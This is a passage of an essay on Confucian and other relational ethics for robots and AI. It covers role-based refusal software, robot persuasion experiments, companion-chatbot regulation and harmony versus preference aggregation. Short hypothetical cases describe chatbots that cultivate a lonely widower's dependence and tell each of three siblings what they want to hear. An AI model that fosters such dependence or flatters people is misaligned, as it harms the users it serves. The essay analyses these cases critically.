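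She compares her Confucian robot with two others. The Kantian robot may choose only options that could serve as a universal law for other robots, and it must never treat people merely as means. The utilitarian robot picks whatever brings the most benefit, or prevents the greater harm, for everyone involved.

| Robot | Lever case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian | Probably cannot decide | Does not push |
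| Utilitarian | Pulls the lever | Pushes the man |
| Confucian, as trolley driver or railway supervisor | Pulls the lever | Does not push |
| Confucian, as passer-by | Does nothing | Does not push |

The Kantian robot gets stuck at the lever because it has to work out what would happen if all robots did the same, and it lacks the intuition that lets people settle such questions quickly. A Kantian could object that Liu's version of the test causes this problem. Kant asks whether the principle behind an act could hold for everyone, but Liu has the robot test the option itself, which, as she recognises, makes it calculate consequences.

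The utilitarian robot only compares five with one. Liu thinks utilitarianism is tolerable among humans only because nobody follows it completely, while a robot would have no sentiments to hold it back. She also cites a study of self-driving cars by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which participants agreed that a car should sacrifice its passengers to save more people, but for themselves preferred a car that protects its passengers.

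The seven rules alone do not support the verdicts on the Confucian robot. When the robot driver pulls the lever, it kills someone who would have lived if it had left the lever alone. CR2 seems to forbid this, so the justification must come from CR1, on the reading that a driver's duty is to cause the least harm it can. But in the footbridge case the robot is a railway safety inspector, and preventing deaths on the line sounds like an inspector's duty too. Liu holds that no Confucian robot would push the man, whatever its role. This is plausible if we add that no railway job includes throwing bystanders onto the track, but that premise comes from facts about railway work, not from her rules.

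The wording of a robot's role can therefore affect whom it saves. Liu considers a self-driving car that could hit a tree to avoid a disaster for a school bus. She thinks its role is to keep its own driver safe, so it should not sacrifice him. In her trolley case, by contrast, the driver's role is to consider everyone on the tracks. If a manufacturer described the car's role as getting through traffic with the least harm to anybody, CR1 would require the car to hit the tree. Customers would probably buy fewer of those cars, so the manufacturer has a reason to choose the first description. Negotiating the role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, would at least give the children's parents a say.

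The verdict on the passer-by is the hardest to accept, because five people die while a robot that could save them stands next to the lever. Liu defends it as a general policy. When action and inaction would both cause harm, she wants robots that can regulate themselves to choose inaction, because a robot that intervened whenever it calculated a net benefit could do enormous damage. The policy works less well when rescuing people is the robot's job. In an experiment she describes, by Alan Winfield and colleagues, a robot had to stop other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. It reliably saved one, but with two in danger it hesitated in almost half of the trials and lost both. CR1 would require a rescue robot to save people, but none of the seven rules specifies whom to save first, whereas a human lifeguard would swim to the nearest person.

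### Preferences return inside CR2

*Shu* begins with one's own wishes, which a robot lacks, so Liu proposes programming a scale of human preferences into it. She borrows the design from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who described a machine with a preference ordering, an ability to learn from experience, and "pain sensors" that signal damage to its body. Her robot would give a negative value to harming people and to damaging itself, and CR2 would require it to avoid the outcomes people like least.

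A rule that expresses a Confucian virtue therefore needs the kind of data that preference-based alignment collects, and it inherits some of the same problems. Suppose a hospital robot learns that patients dislike pain more than almost anything, but one patient refuses morphine because he wants to be alert when his daughter visits. A nurse practising *shu* would imagine herself in his position and then check with him. A robot that relied on what patients generally prefer would misjudge what he wants, unless it also had a way to learn his own preferences.

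CR2 only rules out the bottom of the scale, whereas RLHF pushes for the highest score. Liu argues that people agree more about what they don't want, such as humiliation or theft, than about what they do want, so a negative rule is less likely to force one person's tastes on another. Putnam's ordering is also partial, so it can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. That would suit choices like the emigrant's, although Liu doesn't develop the point.

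The order of the scale still matters greatly. Liu allows that people may dislike radical injustice more than physical harm, and she accepts that robots with a suitable role and preference ordering could then join an uprising against injustice. This gives whoever compiles the scale a lot of power, and it fits badly with her wish for robots that keep to narrow jobs.

### Software that refuses by role

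Liu does not address the engineering, but researchers at the Colorado School of Mines have built a small part of such a system. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) call their work the first computational approach that puts relational roles at the centre of moral reasoning and communication. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, they describe a program that lets a robot refuse an improper request and explain why.

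The program stores relationships as a graph. Each person or robot is a point, and each line between two points carries a pair of roles. The entry

Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student)

means that Nao, a small humanoid robot, is the teacher of a student called Jesse. The program also stores facts about the situation, such as taking_exam(Jesse). Finally, it has a list of norms, each of which has the form

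C ∧ Rel(a, b, role of a, role of b) ⇒ D Act

Here C is the context, ∧ means "and", and D labels the action Act as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Under one norm, if b is taking an exam and a is b's teacher, a is forbidden to give b the answer.

Suppose Jesse asks Nao for the answer to question 7. The program selects every norm that forbids this action and whose context and relationship are both currently true. If it selects none, it has found no objection. Here it selects the exam norm, but it would have selected none if Jesse had already handed in her paper. It then fills in a template to produce one of four refusals. The bare refusal says only that Nao cannot give her the answer. The contextual refusal adds that she is taking an exam. The role refusal instead adds that she is Nao's student and that "a good teacher should not give their student answers". The fullest version gives both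 reasons.

The Confucian tradition has five model relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Wen and colleagues use four that suit a robot better: supervisor and subordinate, adept and novice, teammates, and friends. They filmed a scene for each. In an exam room, the robot is the teacher. In an office, someone asks the robot to tell its supervisor, Riley, to take out the trash. In a machine shop, someone asks it to fetch a toolbox that its teammate Sam is using. In a conference room, someone asks it to make sure its friend Alex doesn't find out about a meeting.

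There were 16 videos, with four types of refusal for each of the four scenes. Each of the 120 online participants watched four videos, one from each scene and each with a different type of refusal. They rated how much they trusted the robot, how well they understood its decisions, and how intelligent it seemed.

A refusal with any reason generally did better than a bare one, but the best reason depended on the scene. When the robot was a subordinate, people trusted its reliability more if it mentioned the role than if it mentioned only the context. Wen and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 205 for this result, meaning the data are about 205 times more likely if there is a difference than if there is none. When the robot was a teacher, the order reversed, with a Bayes factor of about 33 in favour of context. The two reasons worked equally well when the robot was a teammate. When it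 was a friend, giving a reason improved only people's confidence that they understood the robot.

Wen and colleagues think the problem was what each reason implied. They reject the explanation that people dislike a robot asserting its authority, because people had no objection when the robot teacher mentioned its role and the exam together. Saying that the robot is "in the workplace" explains nothing to someone who doesn't know that Riley is its boss. "I am your teacher", on its own, suggests that a robot who wasn't the teacher could hand over the answers. In another example, a robot refuses to steal something because the job would be noisy during quiet hours, which seems to condone stealing at other times. They conclude that a robot should check what its explanation would permit in other circumstances.

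This is useful advice, and a designer could follow it without any interest in Confucius. Wen and colleagues also point out a weakness in the comparison. Their participants did not know the roles beforehand, so the role refusal told them who Riley was as well as why the robot refused. In a real office, the person asking would usually know the roles already. The participants also watched someone else's request on video rather than being refused themselves.

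### Does role language change what people do?

The same researchers, with Boyoung Kim and Elizabeth Phillips, also tested role-based language as a way to persuade people. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports four online experiments with a total of 316 American crowdworkers. Each worker counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage, watched a video of a Nao robot, and then counted them in a second passage. For some, the robot only gave instructions. Others also heard a norm-based reminder that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment. The rest heard a role-based reminder that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".

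Wen and colleagues expected the norm-based reminder to work better, because role-based language might need time and practice to take effect. Their four experiments differed in when workers filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes. In three of them, the reminders made no difference to accuracy. In the fourth, where workers filled it in right after hearing the robot, the role-based reminder improved accuracy more than the norm-based one (Bayes factor 7.8) or no reminder (17.6). In one other experiment, the role-based reminder improved workers' attitudes towards careful work. The robot's words had no effect on time spent, intentions, or how strongly workers felt that others expected care. Two of about sixteen comparisons were therefore positive, and a sceptic would expect one or two by luck.

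Wen and colleagues had a more interesting explanation, based on the Confucian view that moral growth needs both reflection and practice. The questionnaire may have given workers a chance to reflect on their role. Wen, Kim and colleagues tested this idea in a second paper, *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They gave 119 new participants the same counting task and one of the two reminders. Half of the participants then spent at least six minutes writing about what the robot had told them and whether it was convincing.

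Participants who had reflected made on average 3.6 fewer errors in the second passage than in the first, compared with 0.2 fewer for the others (Bayes factor 35). But the role-based reminder was no better than the norm-based one, with or without reflection, and the data gave moderate evidence of no difference, though the role-based reminder did lead people to write more about roles. Because every participant heard a reminder, the study can't show whether the robot mattered. Six minutes of writing about the importance of good data might have been enough to reduce errors.

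### Advice against cheating

Other experiments used a situation in which honesty costs money. In the 2021 study *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues asked American crowdworkers to roll a virtual die in private and report the first result. A one earned 10 cents, a two earned 30, and so on up to 90 for a five, but a six earned nothing. A Nao robot warned the workers that whatever they claimed would reduce the amount available to the next participant.

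The robot then gave some of them a sentence of advice, while a control group heard none. The rule-based version called cheating "morally wrong behavior". The identity-based version, which drew on virtue ethics, warned that cheating "will make you a cheater". The role-based version said that a good member of the crowdworking community would not cheat at the expense of other workers.

Kim and colleagues could not see anyone's roll, but a fair die should produce each number about 17% of the time. Of the 199 workers they analysed, only 12 reported a six, when about 33 should have. Fives made up 35% of the reports in the control group, 38% after rule-based advice, 43% after role-based advice and 48% after identity-based advice. No advice group differed significantly from the control group, so the study gives no evidence that advice helped and weak evidence that some of it might have hurt. Kim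 and colleagues had expected role-based advice to work best on workers whose answers to a questionnaire on cultural attitudes were more collectivist, but they found no such pattern.

To test whether advice that fails from a robot might still work from a person, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) repeated the game with 663 crowdworkers, who saw either the robot or a human in the videos. This time they recorded the real rolls, so they knew who had lied. None of the robot's advice reduced cheating. Role-based advice from the human cut the odds of cheating to about 0.38 times the odds without advice, while the human's other advice had no significant effect.

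This is the best result for Confucian wording in the cheating studies, but it is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.14 to 0.95, where 1 means no effect, and the p-value of 0.0465 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Kim and colleagues also compared each kind of advice with no advice separately for the robot and for the human, which does not directly show that role-based advice works better from a human than from a robot.

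*Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (2024), a later, larger paper by Kim, Wen and colleagues, reports three studies with 1,693 people in total. Robot advice again did not deter cheating. The researchers introduced the robot as having moral capacity, in case people had ignored the earlier advice because they didn't expect morality from a machine, but this didn't help. People who attributed more moral capacity to the robot were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues interpret this as psychological reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be restricting your freedom. An alternative reading is that people who had cheated became more conscious of being judged.

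The three studies may include the 199 and 663 people from 2021, who received the same kinds of advice from the same type of robot, so adding the totals could count some people twice. The same applies to the article-counting experiments, because the group's longer 2022 journal version reports the same pattern of results, probably from the same workers. The 119 participants in the reflection study and the students in the donation study below took part in separate experiments.

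### A more generous result

*The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot that encouraged an action instead of forbidding one, and that was in the room with participants instead of on video. Students at George Mason University in Virginia typed up invoices for 15 minutes, and each earned nine lottery tickets for a $50 gift card. A Pepper, a child-sized robot with a tablet on its chest, then told them about a fund for fellow students in difficulty and advised them to give it some of their tickets. With 31 students, the robot appealed to the moral principle of helping people in need. With the other 30, it appealed to their responsibilities as members of the university community, whose friend or friend's friend might need help.

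The median student gave seven tickets after the role-based advice and four after the rule-based advice. The p-value was 0.048 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give nearly 0.1. The experiment had no group without advice, so the role-based advice may have encouraged giving or the rule-based advice may have discouraged it. Kim and colleagues suspect that the rule-based advice did discourage giving to some extent, because the students who felt closest to other students gave the fewest tickets after it, the opposite of what they had predicted.

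Besides describing a role, the role-based speech called the students "Patriots", the name of the university's sports teams, and reminded them of their friends. Fundraisers often appeal to school spirit without drawing on Confucian ideas. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such an appeal could encourage favouritism if people had to divide their gifts between their own group and another. If the fund had helped students at a rival university, the same speech might have reduced donations. Early Confucians expected concern for family and friends to eventually extend to other people, so a fair test of their ethics would have to include giving to people outside the students' own group.

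### Should a robot tell people off?

So far the robots have refused requests or offered advice. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) argues that a robot should sometimes blame a person who asks it to do something wrong, even if this is impolite.

Their argument begins with experiments by Blake Jackson and Tom Williams. Participants read about or watched someone telling a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers, and the robot asking which one. Afterwards, participants found destroying a computer more acceptable than they had before. By asking only which computer to destroy, the robot treated the act itself as settled, so a robot that sticks to practical matters is not necessarily neutral.

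Zhu and colleagues infer that robots could also strengthen norms on purpose, for example by refusing a request. They cite an experiment in which people gave up a task more often when a humanoid robot protested and showed distress. They also cite research showing that blunt language persuades people who already consider an issue important, while people who are not yet convinced respond better to politeness. A robot should therefore match its tone to the seriousness of the act and to what its listener already believes.

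In the *Analects*, a good friend who sees you going wrong should say so, because she cares what kind of person you are becoming and flattery would deprive you of a chance to improve. Zhu and colleagues think a robot teammate has a similar role. They present this as a correction to the belief that Confucians want to please everyone for the sake of harmony. It also fits the distinction between *he* (harmony) and *tong* (sameness), since a friend who never objects offers only sameness. Zhu and colleagues even propose that the ability to rebuke should be one criterion for whether a machine is a moral agent.

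In support, Zhu and colleagues quote an earlier version of Liu's rule that a robot must help people to improve morally. But Liu explains in 2023 that helping means acting on a person's explicit request, and that a robot should not decide for itself what would be good for someone. She also wants robots to be humble and never dismissive or defiant. Under her rules, a robot should politely refuse to destroy the computer and say nothing more. Zhu and colleagues could answer with *Analects* 14.7, which Liu also discusses, where loyalty to a ruler includes offering him counsel. But a minister offers counsel from a position he has held for some time, and a friend who criticizes can be criticized in return. A newly delivered robot has neither kind of standing, and whether it could earn any depends on how it and a person interact over months.

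The cheating studies also give reason for caution about having robots rebuke people. Identity-based advice, which told people that they would become cheaters, was the closest to a rebuke, and the group that heard it reported the most fives. Kim and colleagues wondered whether it might backfire when a robot reminds people of a bad self-image. The later finding that people cheated more when they saw the robot as morally capable is consistent with this. Neither result is conclusive, because the robot in those studies spoke to strangers before they had done anything, whereas a rebuke responds to a request that someone has made. Robots may also be able to loosen norms more easily than they can tighten them, since people may welcome permission more than restraint, especially when money is at stake.

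The robot may also be wrong. Suppose the owner of the computer wants it destroyed because it holds old medical records. A robot that refused would inconvenience her, but one that rebuked her would be accusing an innocent person. In this case it should ask why she wants the computer destroyed, a question that doesn't take the act for granted as "which one?" did. Wen and colleagues worry more generally that the norms written into software like theirs may represent only the values of people in power. A robot that blamed people on the basis of those norms would be enforcing those values.

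### An American Confucian robot

Liu and the Colorado group did this work in the United States. The article-counting experiments and the first die-rolling study recruited only people there, and the donation study used students at an American university. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the donation study in East Asian countries where Confucian ideas have long been part of social life. Starting elsewhere is reasonable because the Colorado group want robots that draw on several ethical traditions, and an idea that worked only on people raised with it would be less useful for that. But crowdworkers who take one-off jobs from strangers may have little "community" for a role-based appeal to invoke. A stronger test would use a role that people already have, such as older sister or head nurse, among people who recognise its duties.

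### The test of influence

Liu cites the tradition in her rules, so the answer to (a) is yes. The answer to (b) is mostly no, because her test cases come from Western philosophy and her problem, how to write moral rules for machines, comes from machine ethics. She proposes a change in what a robot should aim at but builds nothing, so the answers to (c) and (d) are no.

The Colorado software does better. The Confucian tradition supplied its problem and changed how it represents norms, because the program cannot decide whether an act is forbidden without looking up who stands in what relationship to whom. The change is modest, since each norm is still an if-then prohibition of the kind a deontologist would write, with the relationship as one more condition. Computer administrators have long granted access to files by role in a similar way. The graph of relationships also stays as the programmer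 left it, unlike the roles that Ames and Rosemont describe. On (d), the comparison between role and context was fair, and neither performed better overall.

In the persuasion experiments, the Confucian contribution was the wording of a short message. Most of the studies compared it with rule-based wording and a control group, as question (d) requires, and most of them found no advantage. A Confucian idea did better in the reflection study. The Confucian emphasis on self-examination led Wen and colleagues in Colorado to change the design of an experiment, and people who reflected made fewer mistakes, though someone with no knowledge of Confucianism might have suggested the same exercise.

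## Judging an AI by its relationships over time

A friend of ten years has the standing to tell you that you drink too much, but a robot that arrived last week probably doesn't, even if it uses the same words. According to the relational claim about alignment, some duties arise from the history between two parties, such as a promise, a habit of confiding, or a dependence that one of them has encouraged. Rating a single answer cannot reveal these duties.

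The kind of relationship matters as well as its history. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a person who tells a chatbot he is lonely and depressed and has no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the subject and recommends he look for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it looks like a fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems. Earp and colleagues explain such differences by the functions people expect a relationship to serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating.

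A developer could handle this example by telling annotators which role the chatbot fills. But suppose the screening app had listened to the man every night for five months and encouraged him to confide in it. Changing the subject would then be worse than on the first night, although the app's role would be the same.

### A companion whose every reply is preferred

Suppose a widower starts talking to a companion chatbot in January. Each evening it could reply warmly and invite him to keep talking, or reply just as kindly and mention that his chess club meets that night. Three out of four annotators prefer the first reply, and so does he. The developer trains on such choices, so the chatbot invites him to keep talking every evening. By June he has left the club, and he lets his daughter's calls ring because he is in the middle of a conversation with the chatbot.

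No reply was rude, false or dangerous. The warm reply may have been right in January, when he had just lost his wife, but it was wrong in June because of the five months in between, which an annotator comparing two replies would not see. A human friend would probably have broken the pattern without meaning to, by getting tired, going on holiday or needing sympathy herself. Earp and colleagues count immunity to fatigue among the differences between AI systems and humans that may affect how well an AI system can fill a human role.

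Researchers do not know how often this happens. Most studies of close relationships with machines are short laboratory studies or rely on users' own reports, according to the review *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026). The review also finds no agreement on whether a companion should encourage people to see others or simply meet their emotional needs. Some users seem to benefit. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. They were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported by the chatbot, and 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. A developer who simply penalised long conversations could therefore do harm too.

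### The Relate framework

Pasandi and Pasandi propose judging such systems by the relationships they produce. Their framework, Relate, sets aside whether an AI system is conscious, which they think nobody can verify, and asks what obligations follow from the way people interact with it. It has four tiers:

- Tier 0 covers tools such as search engines, which need only ordinary product safety.
- Tier 1 covers systems that adapt to the user, such as recommendation algorithms. Their makers should disclose how they adapt.
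- Tier 2 covers systems that remember users and mirror their emotions. Designers answer for the attachments that result, and should watch for dependence.
- Tier 3 covers systems sold as companions. These need clinical oversight, extra protection for vulnerable users, and a transition period before the company changes a companion's personality.

Before launching a conversational system, a developer would carry out a relational impact assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments that precede large building projects.

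The Replika case shows the purpose of the transition period. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker, Luka, removed romantic and sexual conversation without warning. Roughly half of the chatbot's users had a romantic relationship with it, and many described grief. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on Replika's Reddit forum, though these figures cover only people who chose to post there.

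Pasandi and Pasandi compare Relate with RLHF and with constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback based on a written list of principles. Their comparison, slightly reworded, is:

| | RLHF | Constitutional AI | Relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | A pair of answers | An answer against principles | A relationship |
| Optimises | A learned reward | Compliance with rules | Relational obligations |
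| Period covered | One answer | One answer | Weeks or months |
| Misses | Harm that builds up | Effects that emerge over time | Unsafe single answers |

"Optimises" applies only loosely to the last column. Relate is a scheme for assessing and regulating products. It has no objective function or training method, and Pasandi and Pasandi did not train a model with it.

Pasandi and Pasandi scored seven governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, on criteria such as whether they address long-term relationships with AI. On each criterion, a framework received 0 for no mention, 0.5 for a partial mention and 1 for specific requirements. The average was 0.08 for relational ethics and 0.82 for detecting bias. The gap is plausible, but the figures are hard to trust. Bias is not among the five criteria they list, and an average of seven such scores must be a multiple of 1/14, such as 0.07 or 0.14,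 so it can't be 0.08. They may have averaged several criteria together, but they offer the full rubric only on request.

They also filled in a sample impact assessment for Replika as it worked before the change, placing the app in Tier 3 because of features such as persistent memory, a consistent persona and points for frequent use. The widower's chatbot would have had features like these on his first evening, so its tier would be the same in January as in June. Telling those months apart would require measuring his attachment, and Pasandi and Pasandi concede that validated instruments for this "do not yet exist".

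### Can a reward cover six months?

Pasandi and Pasandi make the stronger claim that "preference optimization cannot represent relational ethics at all". They argue that a preference is something a user would choose if asked, whereas a system's design produces relational obligations, often without anyone choosing them.

A defender of RLHF can reply that a reward can cover a long interaction as well as a single answer. Suppose judges compare two six-month records. In record W, the chatbot always gave the warm reply and the man lost touch with his friends. In record C, it sometimes mentioned the club and he kept going. If 75% of the judges prefer C, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward about 1.1 higher than W's. Scoring each reply separately favours W instead, because the warm reply scores about 1.1 higher every evening, which adds up to 198 over 180 evenings. The judges could also be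 grief counsellors, who could label the records by what the chatbot owed him rather than by what he would have chosen. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise utility functions, accept that one defined over whole histories can capture promise-keeping.

So the claim is too strong if it is about what a reward can represent. It describes current practice much better, because the data for such a reward would be very hard to collect. Each label takes six months. No one can live through both records, so judges would have to compare different people, one of whom may have been lonelier to begin with. They couldn't tell from a low score for the whole period which evening went wrong. They would also have to read months of intimate conversation. The widower's own judgment is doubtful, since by June he may sincerely prefer staying at home.

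A simpler method would show annotators a summary of the past months before they compare two replies to tonight's message. An annotator who learned that he used to go out three times a week might well choose the reply that mentions the club. Constitutional training could use the same summary, with a principle such as "if someone relies on you for company, care whether he has other company". Without the summary, the model could have the right principle but lack the information showing that it applied.

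*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) recommends training that accounts for long-term wellbeing in four areas: cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional life, and agency and identity. But a chatbot could learn to exploit any measure of these. If a developer rewarded it each time the widower left the house, it might learn to nag him until he went for a walk to escape it.

Adjusting a model's reward also cannot fulfil some relational duties. Luka caused the grief of February 2023 by changing Replika, not through any reply the chatbot gave. Earp and colleagues call human–AI relationships "layered" because the provider shapes the conversation. Training a model differently cannot stop its provider from withdrawing it or from charging a lonely man more for affection. Pasandi and Pasandi therefore have a good case for rules on companies as well as better training.

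The lawsuit against Character.ai, another of their main examples, is weaker evidence for their view. It concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of daily conversation with the company's chatbots, and the parties disclosed a settlement in January 2026. His attachment over those months matters, but the court filings also contain replies to his talk of suicide that were dangerous in themselves, and ordinary rating of single answers should have caught them.

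### Tools, servants or partners?

Relate would give a Tier 3 companion some moral consideration as a precaution, in case it can suffer. Daniel Bell, a political theorist, and the philosopher Wang Pei take a different view in their book *Just Hierarchy* (2020). They defend some unequal relationships as morally justified, including those between parents and children, and they put humans above machines in what they call a master–slave relation. Replying to Stephen Angle in *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Bell later wrote that the metaphor "is not exact" and that master and servant might have been better.

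Qin Zhu, who also led the paper on robot rebukes, gives the fullest account of the chapter in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Zhu finds two ideas in it. The first, the hierarchy, comes largely from Marx, in whose higher communism machines do the necessary labour while people develop as they like. The second, which is Confucian, is that a community should encourage a technology that helps people fulfil the obligations of their roles and restrict one that gets in the way. By this test, a community should encourage a robot that does the laundry so that a son has time to sit with his mother. It should restrict a cute robot that takes over all his caring and convinces his mother that it cares about her more than he does.

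Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, suggests that makers of care robots could make them ugly so that people are less likely to grow attached. He accepts AI teachers only where no human teacher is available, because a Confucian teacher wins a student's trust, sets an example, and eats and sings with the class.

Making robots ugly may not be enough to prevent attachment. Zhu mentions soldiers who became so attached to their mine-detecting robots that some risked their lives to save them, though nobody designed those machines to be cute. Months of shared danger probably mattered more than appearance. Some patients also need a likeable robot, and Zhu gives the example of those used with autistic children. Hyodol, a South Korean robot for old people, has the endearing form of a child, which draws on *hyo*, the Korean word for filial piety.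 Bell favors ugly robots on the basis of the same Confucian virtue.

The chapter also applies the relational argument to self-driving cars. One proposal is to let each owner choose how considerate her car should be. Bell and Wang object that drivers influence one another. A considerate owner whose car keeps giving way to reckless ones will feel cheated and, after a while, change the setting. They suggest making deference, or *rang* (让), the default in every car. A system that satisfied each owner's preferences separately would not account for how those preferences change in response to one another.

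Other Confucians view companion robots more favourably. Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, report a 2024 defence by Fang Xudong, who reads the traditional virtues of a wife as gentleness, obedience and loyalty. He argues that a robot can be programmed to have all three, and that demanding obedience from it wrongs no woman because it is a thing. Wang answered that this is closer to individualism than to Confucianism, because it keeps only the wife's submission and discards the marriage. Qiu and Cheng add that early Confucians put respect at the centre of marriage, and they think the owner has to deceive himself by believing that the robot returns his feelings while knowing that it is a machine.

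Fang, Bell and Wang agree that an AI companion is a thing, so they disagree mainly about what happens to the person who uses it. Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, worries most about the promise that users need never be alone. In Confucian texts, the exemplary person should be watchful over himself when alone, because only then can he examine motives that nobody else sees. Friendship is for people who have already done some of this self-examination. A companion that fills every quiet hour would therefore damage a person's capacity for friendship as well as take up the time for it.

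Her argument is stronger for a student with a full life than for the widower, who already has too much solitude. Qiu and Cheng allow that companions might relieve the symptoms of isolation but deny that companions can replace family. Bell's exception for places without teachers could extend to a man with no living relatives. But the widower has a daughter and a chess club, and the chatbot is one reason he sees less of them.

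A Confucian could also see a machine as a partner without thinking it conscious. *Li*, or ritual propriety, requires people to play their parts well in a shared activity, and a rescue robot and its engineer share one. An engineer who smashed the robot for fun would fail in her own part, whether or not it had rights. Angle makes a related suggestion in his review. Drawing on the *Western Inscription* by the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, he suggests treating relations throughout the cosmos as degrees of kinship, governed by care and reciprocity. If that covered machines, they would be something like very distant relatives. Reciprocity is the difficulty, since the widower's chatbot needs nothing he could give it.

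### Ubuntu

Relational ethics also has sources outside Confucianism, such as Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa which holds that people are persons through their relations with others. Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in a 2020 paper. Wright (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, summarises Mhlambi as wanting to replace the belief that rationality makes someone a person. On this view, the harms of automated decisions are violations of relational personhood, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper (2020). If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, a critic concerned with rationality would ask whether it weighed her data correctly, while a critic who follows Ubuntu might also ask whether anyone in the bank still has to listen to her.

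Ubuntu also affects how people should build AI. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, Mhlambi said that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine. He stresses equity and empowerment, whereas Confucian roles are mostly unequal, so his approach gives less support to a hierarchy in which the expert or parent decides.

### The test of influence

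Mhlambi's paper cites its tradition and bases its description of the problem on Ubuntu, so the answers to (a) and (b) are yes. It contains no trained system or comparison, so the answers to (c) and (d) are no. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticises much of the writing on Ubuntu and AI for listing familiar concerns and introducing Ubuntu as the remedy without showing how it changes the analysis. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) makes the same complaint about relational ethics generally, saying that it rarely reaches developers as principles they can act on.

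Relate draws on feminist and posthumanist thought rather than on Confucius. Its problem comes from those traditions, and its impact assessment would change how developers evaluate a product, so the answer to (c) is partly yes. But Pasandi and Pasandi tried the assessment only on Replika, after Replika's failures were widely known. To answer (d), they would need to assess new products and check whether the assessment predicts harm better than an ordinary safety review. Earp and colleagues also offer a framework but no trained system.

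For Bell and Wang, the answers to (a) and (b) are yes. Their design rules are specific enough to change a product, but they report no robot built to them, so the answer to (c) is no for now. A simple experiment could test (d). Researchers could give some families an ugly care robot and others a cute one that does the same chores, and count the children's visits before the robot arrives and six months later. If visits fell equally in both groups, the rule about ugliness would be wrong, but the Confucian concern behind it would still be a good reason to count visits.

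## Harmony as an alternative to adding up preferences

The widower and his chatbot were only two parties, but a general-purpose assistant serves millions of people who want incompatible things, sometimes from one another. A developer who trains one reward model on everybody's choices in effect adds their preferences together, an approach Harsanyi's theorem supports. Confucian philosophers ask instead how people who continue to disagree can live and work well together, which they call *he* (和), or harmony.

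### Soup, music and roommates

The classical explanation of *he* (harmony) comes from a conversation between a duke and his minister, Yan Zi, around 530 BCE. As Zhao Tingyang retells it in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (2009), the duke said he most appreciated people who shared his opinions, since sameness meant harmony. Yan Zi answered that nobody could bear soup made of water and more water, or music without differences, and that the same applied to a lord and his minister. In Chenyang Li's translation, in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008), Yan Zi's cook mixes fish and meat with vinegar, sauce, salt and plum, making up for what is lacking and reducing what is excessive.

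Li reads *Analects* 13.23, which says that the exemplary person harmonises without seeking sameness, as advice to respect different opinions and work with the people who hold them. *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (Li, 2014) develops this into a definition of harmony, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out. Harmony requires at least two parties who interact, usually with conflicting dispositions. It comes in degrees, and a group has more of it the better it adjusts differences, reconciles conflicts and creates "constructive conditions for the healthy existence of all parties".

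On this definition, harmony doesn't require consensus, so the three siblings arranging their mother's care can have harmony and still disagree about whether she should move. Harmony also differs from obedience. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, said that to harmonise with others in wickedness is fawning, and Li warns against both surrendering to opponents merely to avoid a confrontation and going all out to defeat them. Metz (2016) notes that Li also distinguishes harmony from mere peace and from conformity to a fixed order.

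Harmony is harder to distinguish from compromise. The review imagines two roommates who both want the living room from eight to ten, one to do research and one to watch television. They agree on alternate evenings and toss a coin for Sundays. This is more harmonious than either of them giving way, but most people would call it a compromise. In Li's own example, one partner is a cardiologist who hates housework, and the other earns little and enjoys housework. A compromise would split the chores in half, while Li would let the couple arrange them around this difference. In the fullest kind of harmony, the parties benefit from their differences instead of only sharing the burden of them.

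Li applies the word "harmony" to a person's inner life, a family, a state and the whole cosmos, and holds that harmony is worth promoting everywhere because it is beautiful. The reviewer finds it odd for roommates to justify a timetable by its beauty, and doubts that anything so inclusive can be a single value. The same doubt applies to engineering, since a "harmony score" that covered both a user's peace of mind and a country's politics would probably measure nothing in particular.

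### Three siblings ask the same chatbot

Suppose each of the siblings privately asks the same chatbot about their mother. It tells the eldest, who has money, that a good nursing home would be worth paying for. It tells the daughter who lives nearby that her mother should stay in her own home. It tells the one with medical training that the other two underestimate the risk of a fall. Each sibling prefers the reply they got to a more critical one, so the sum of their preferences is as high as it could be. But when they next meet, each is more certain than before that the other two are wrong.

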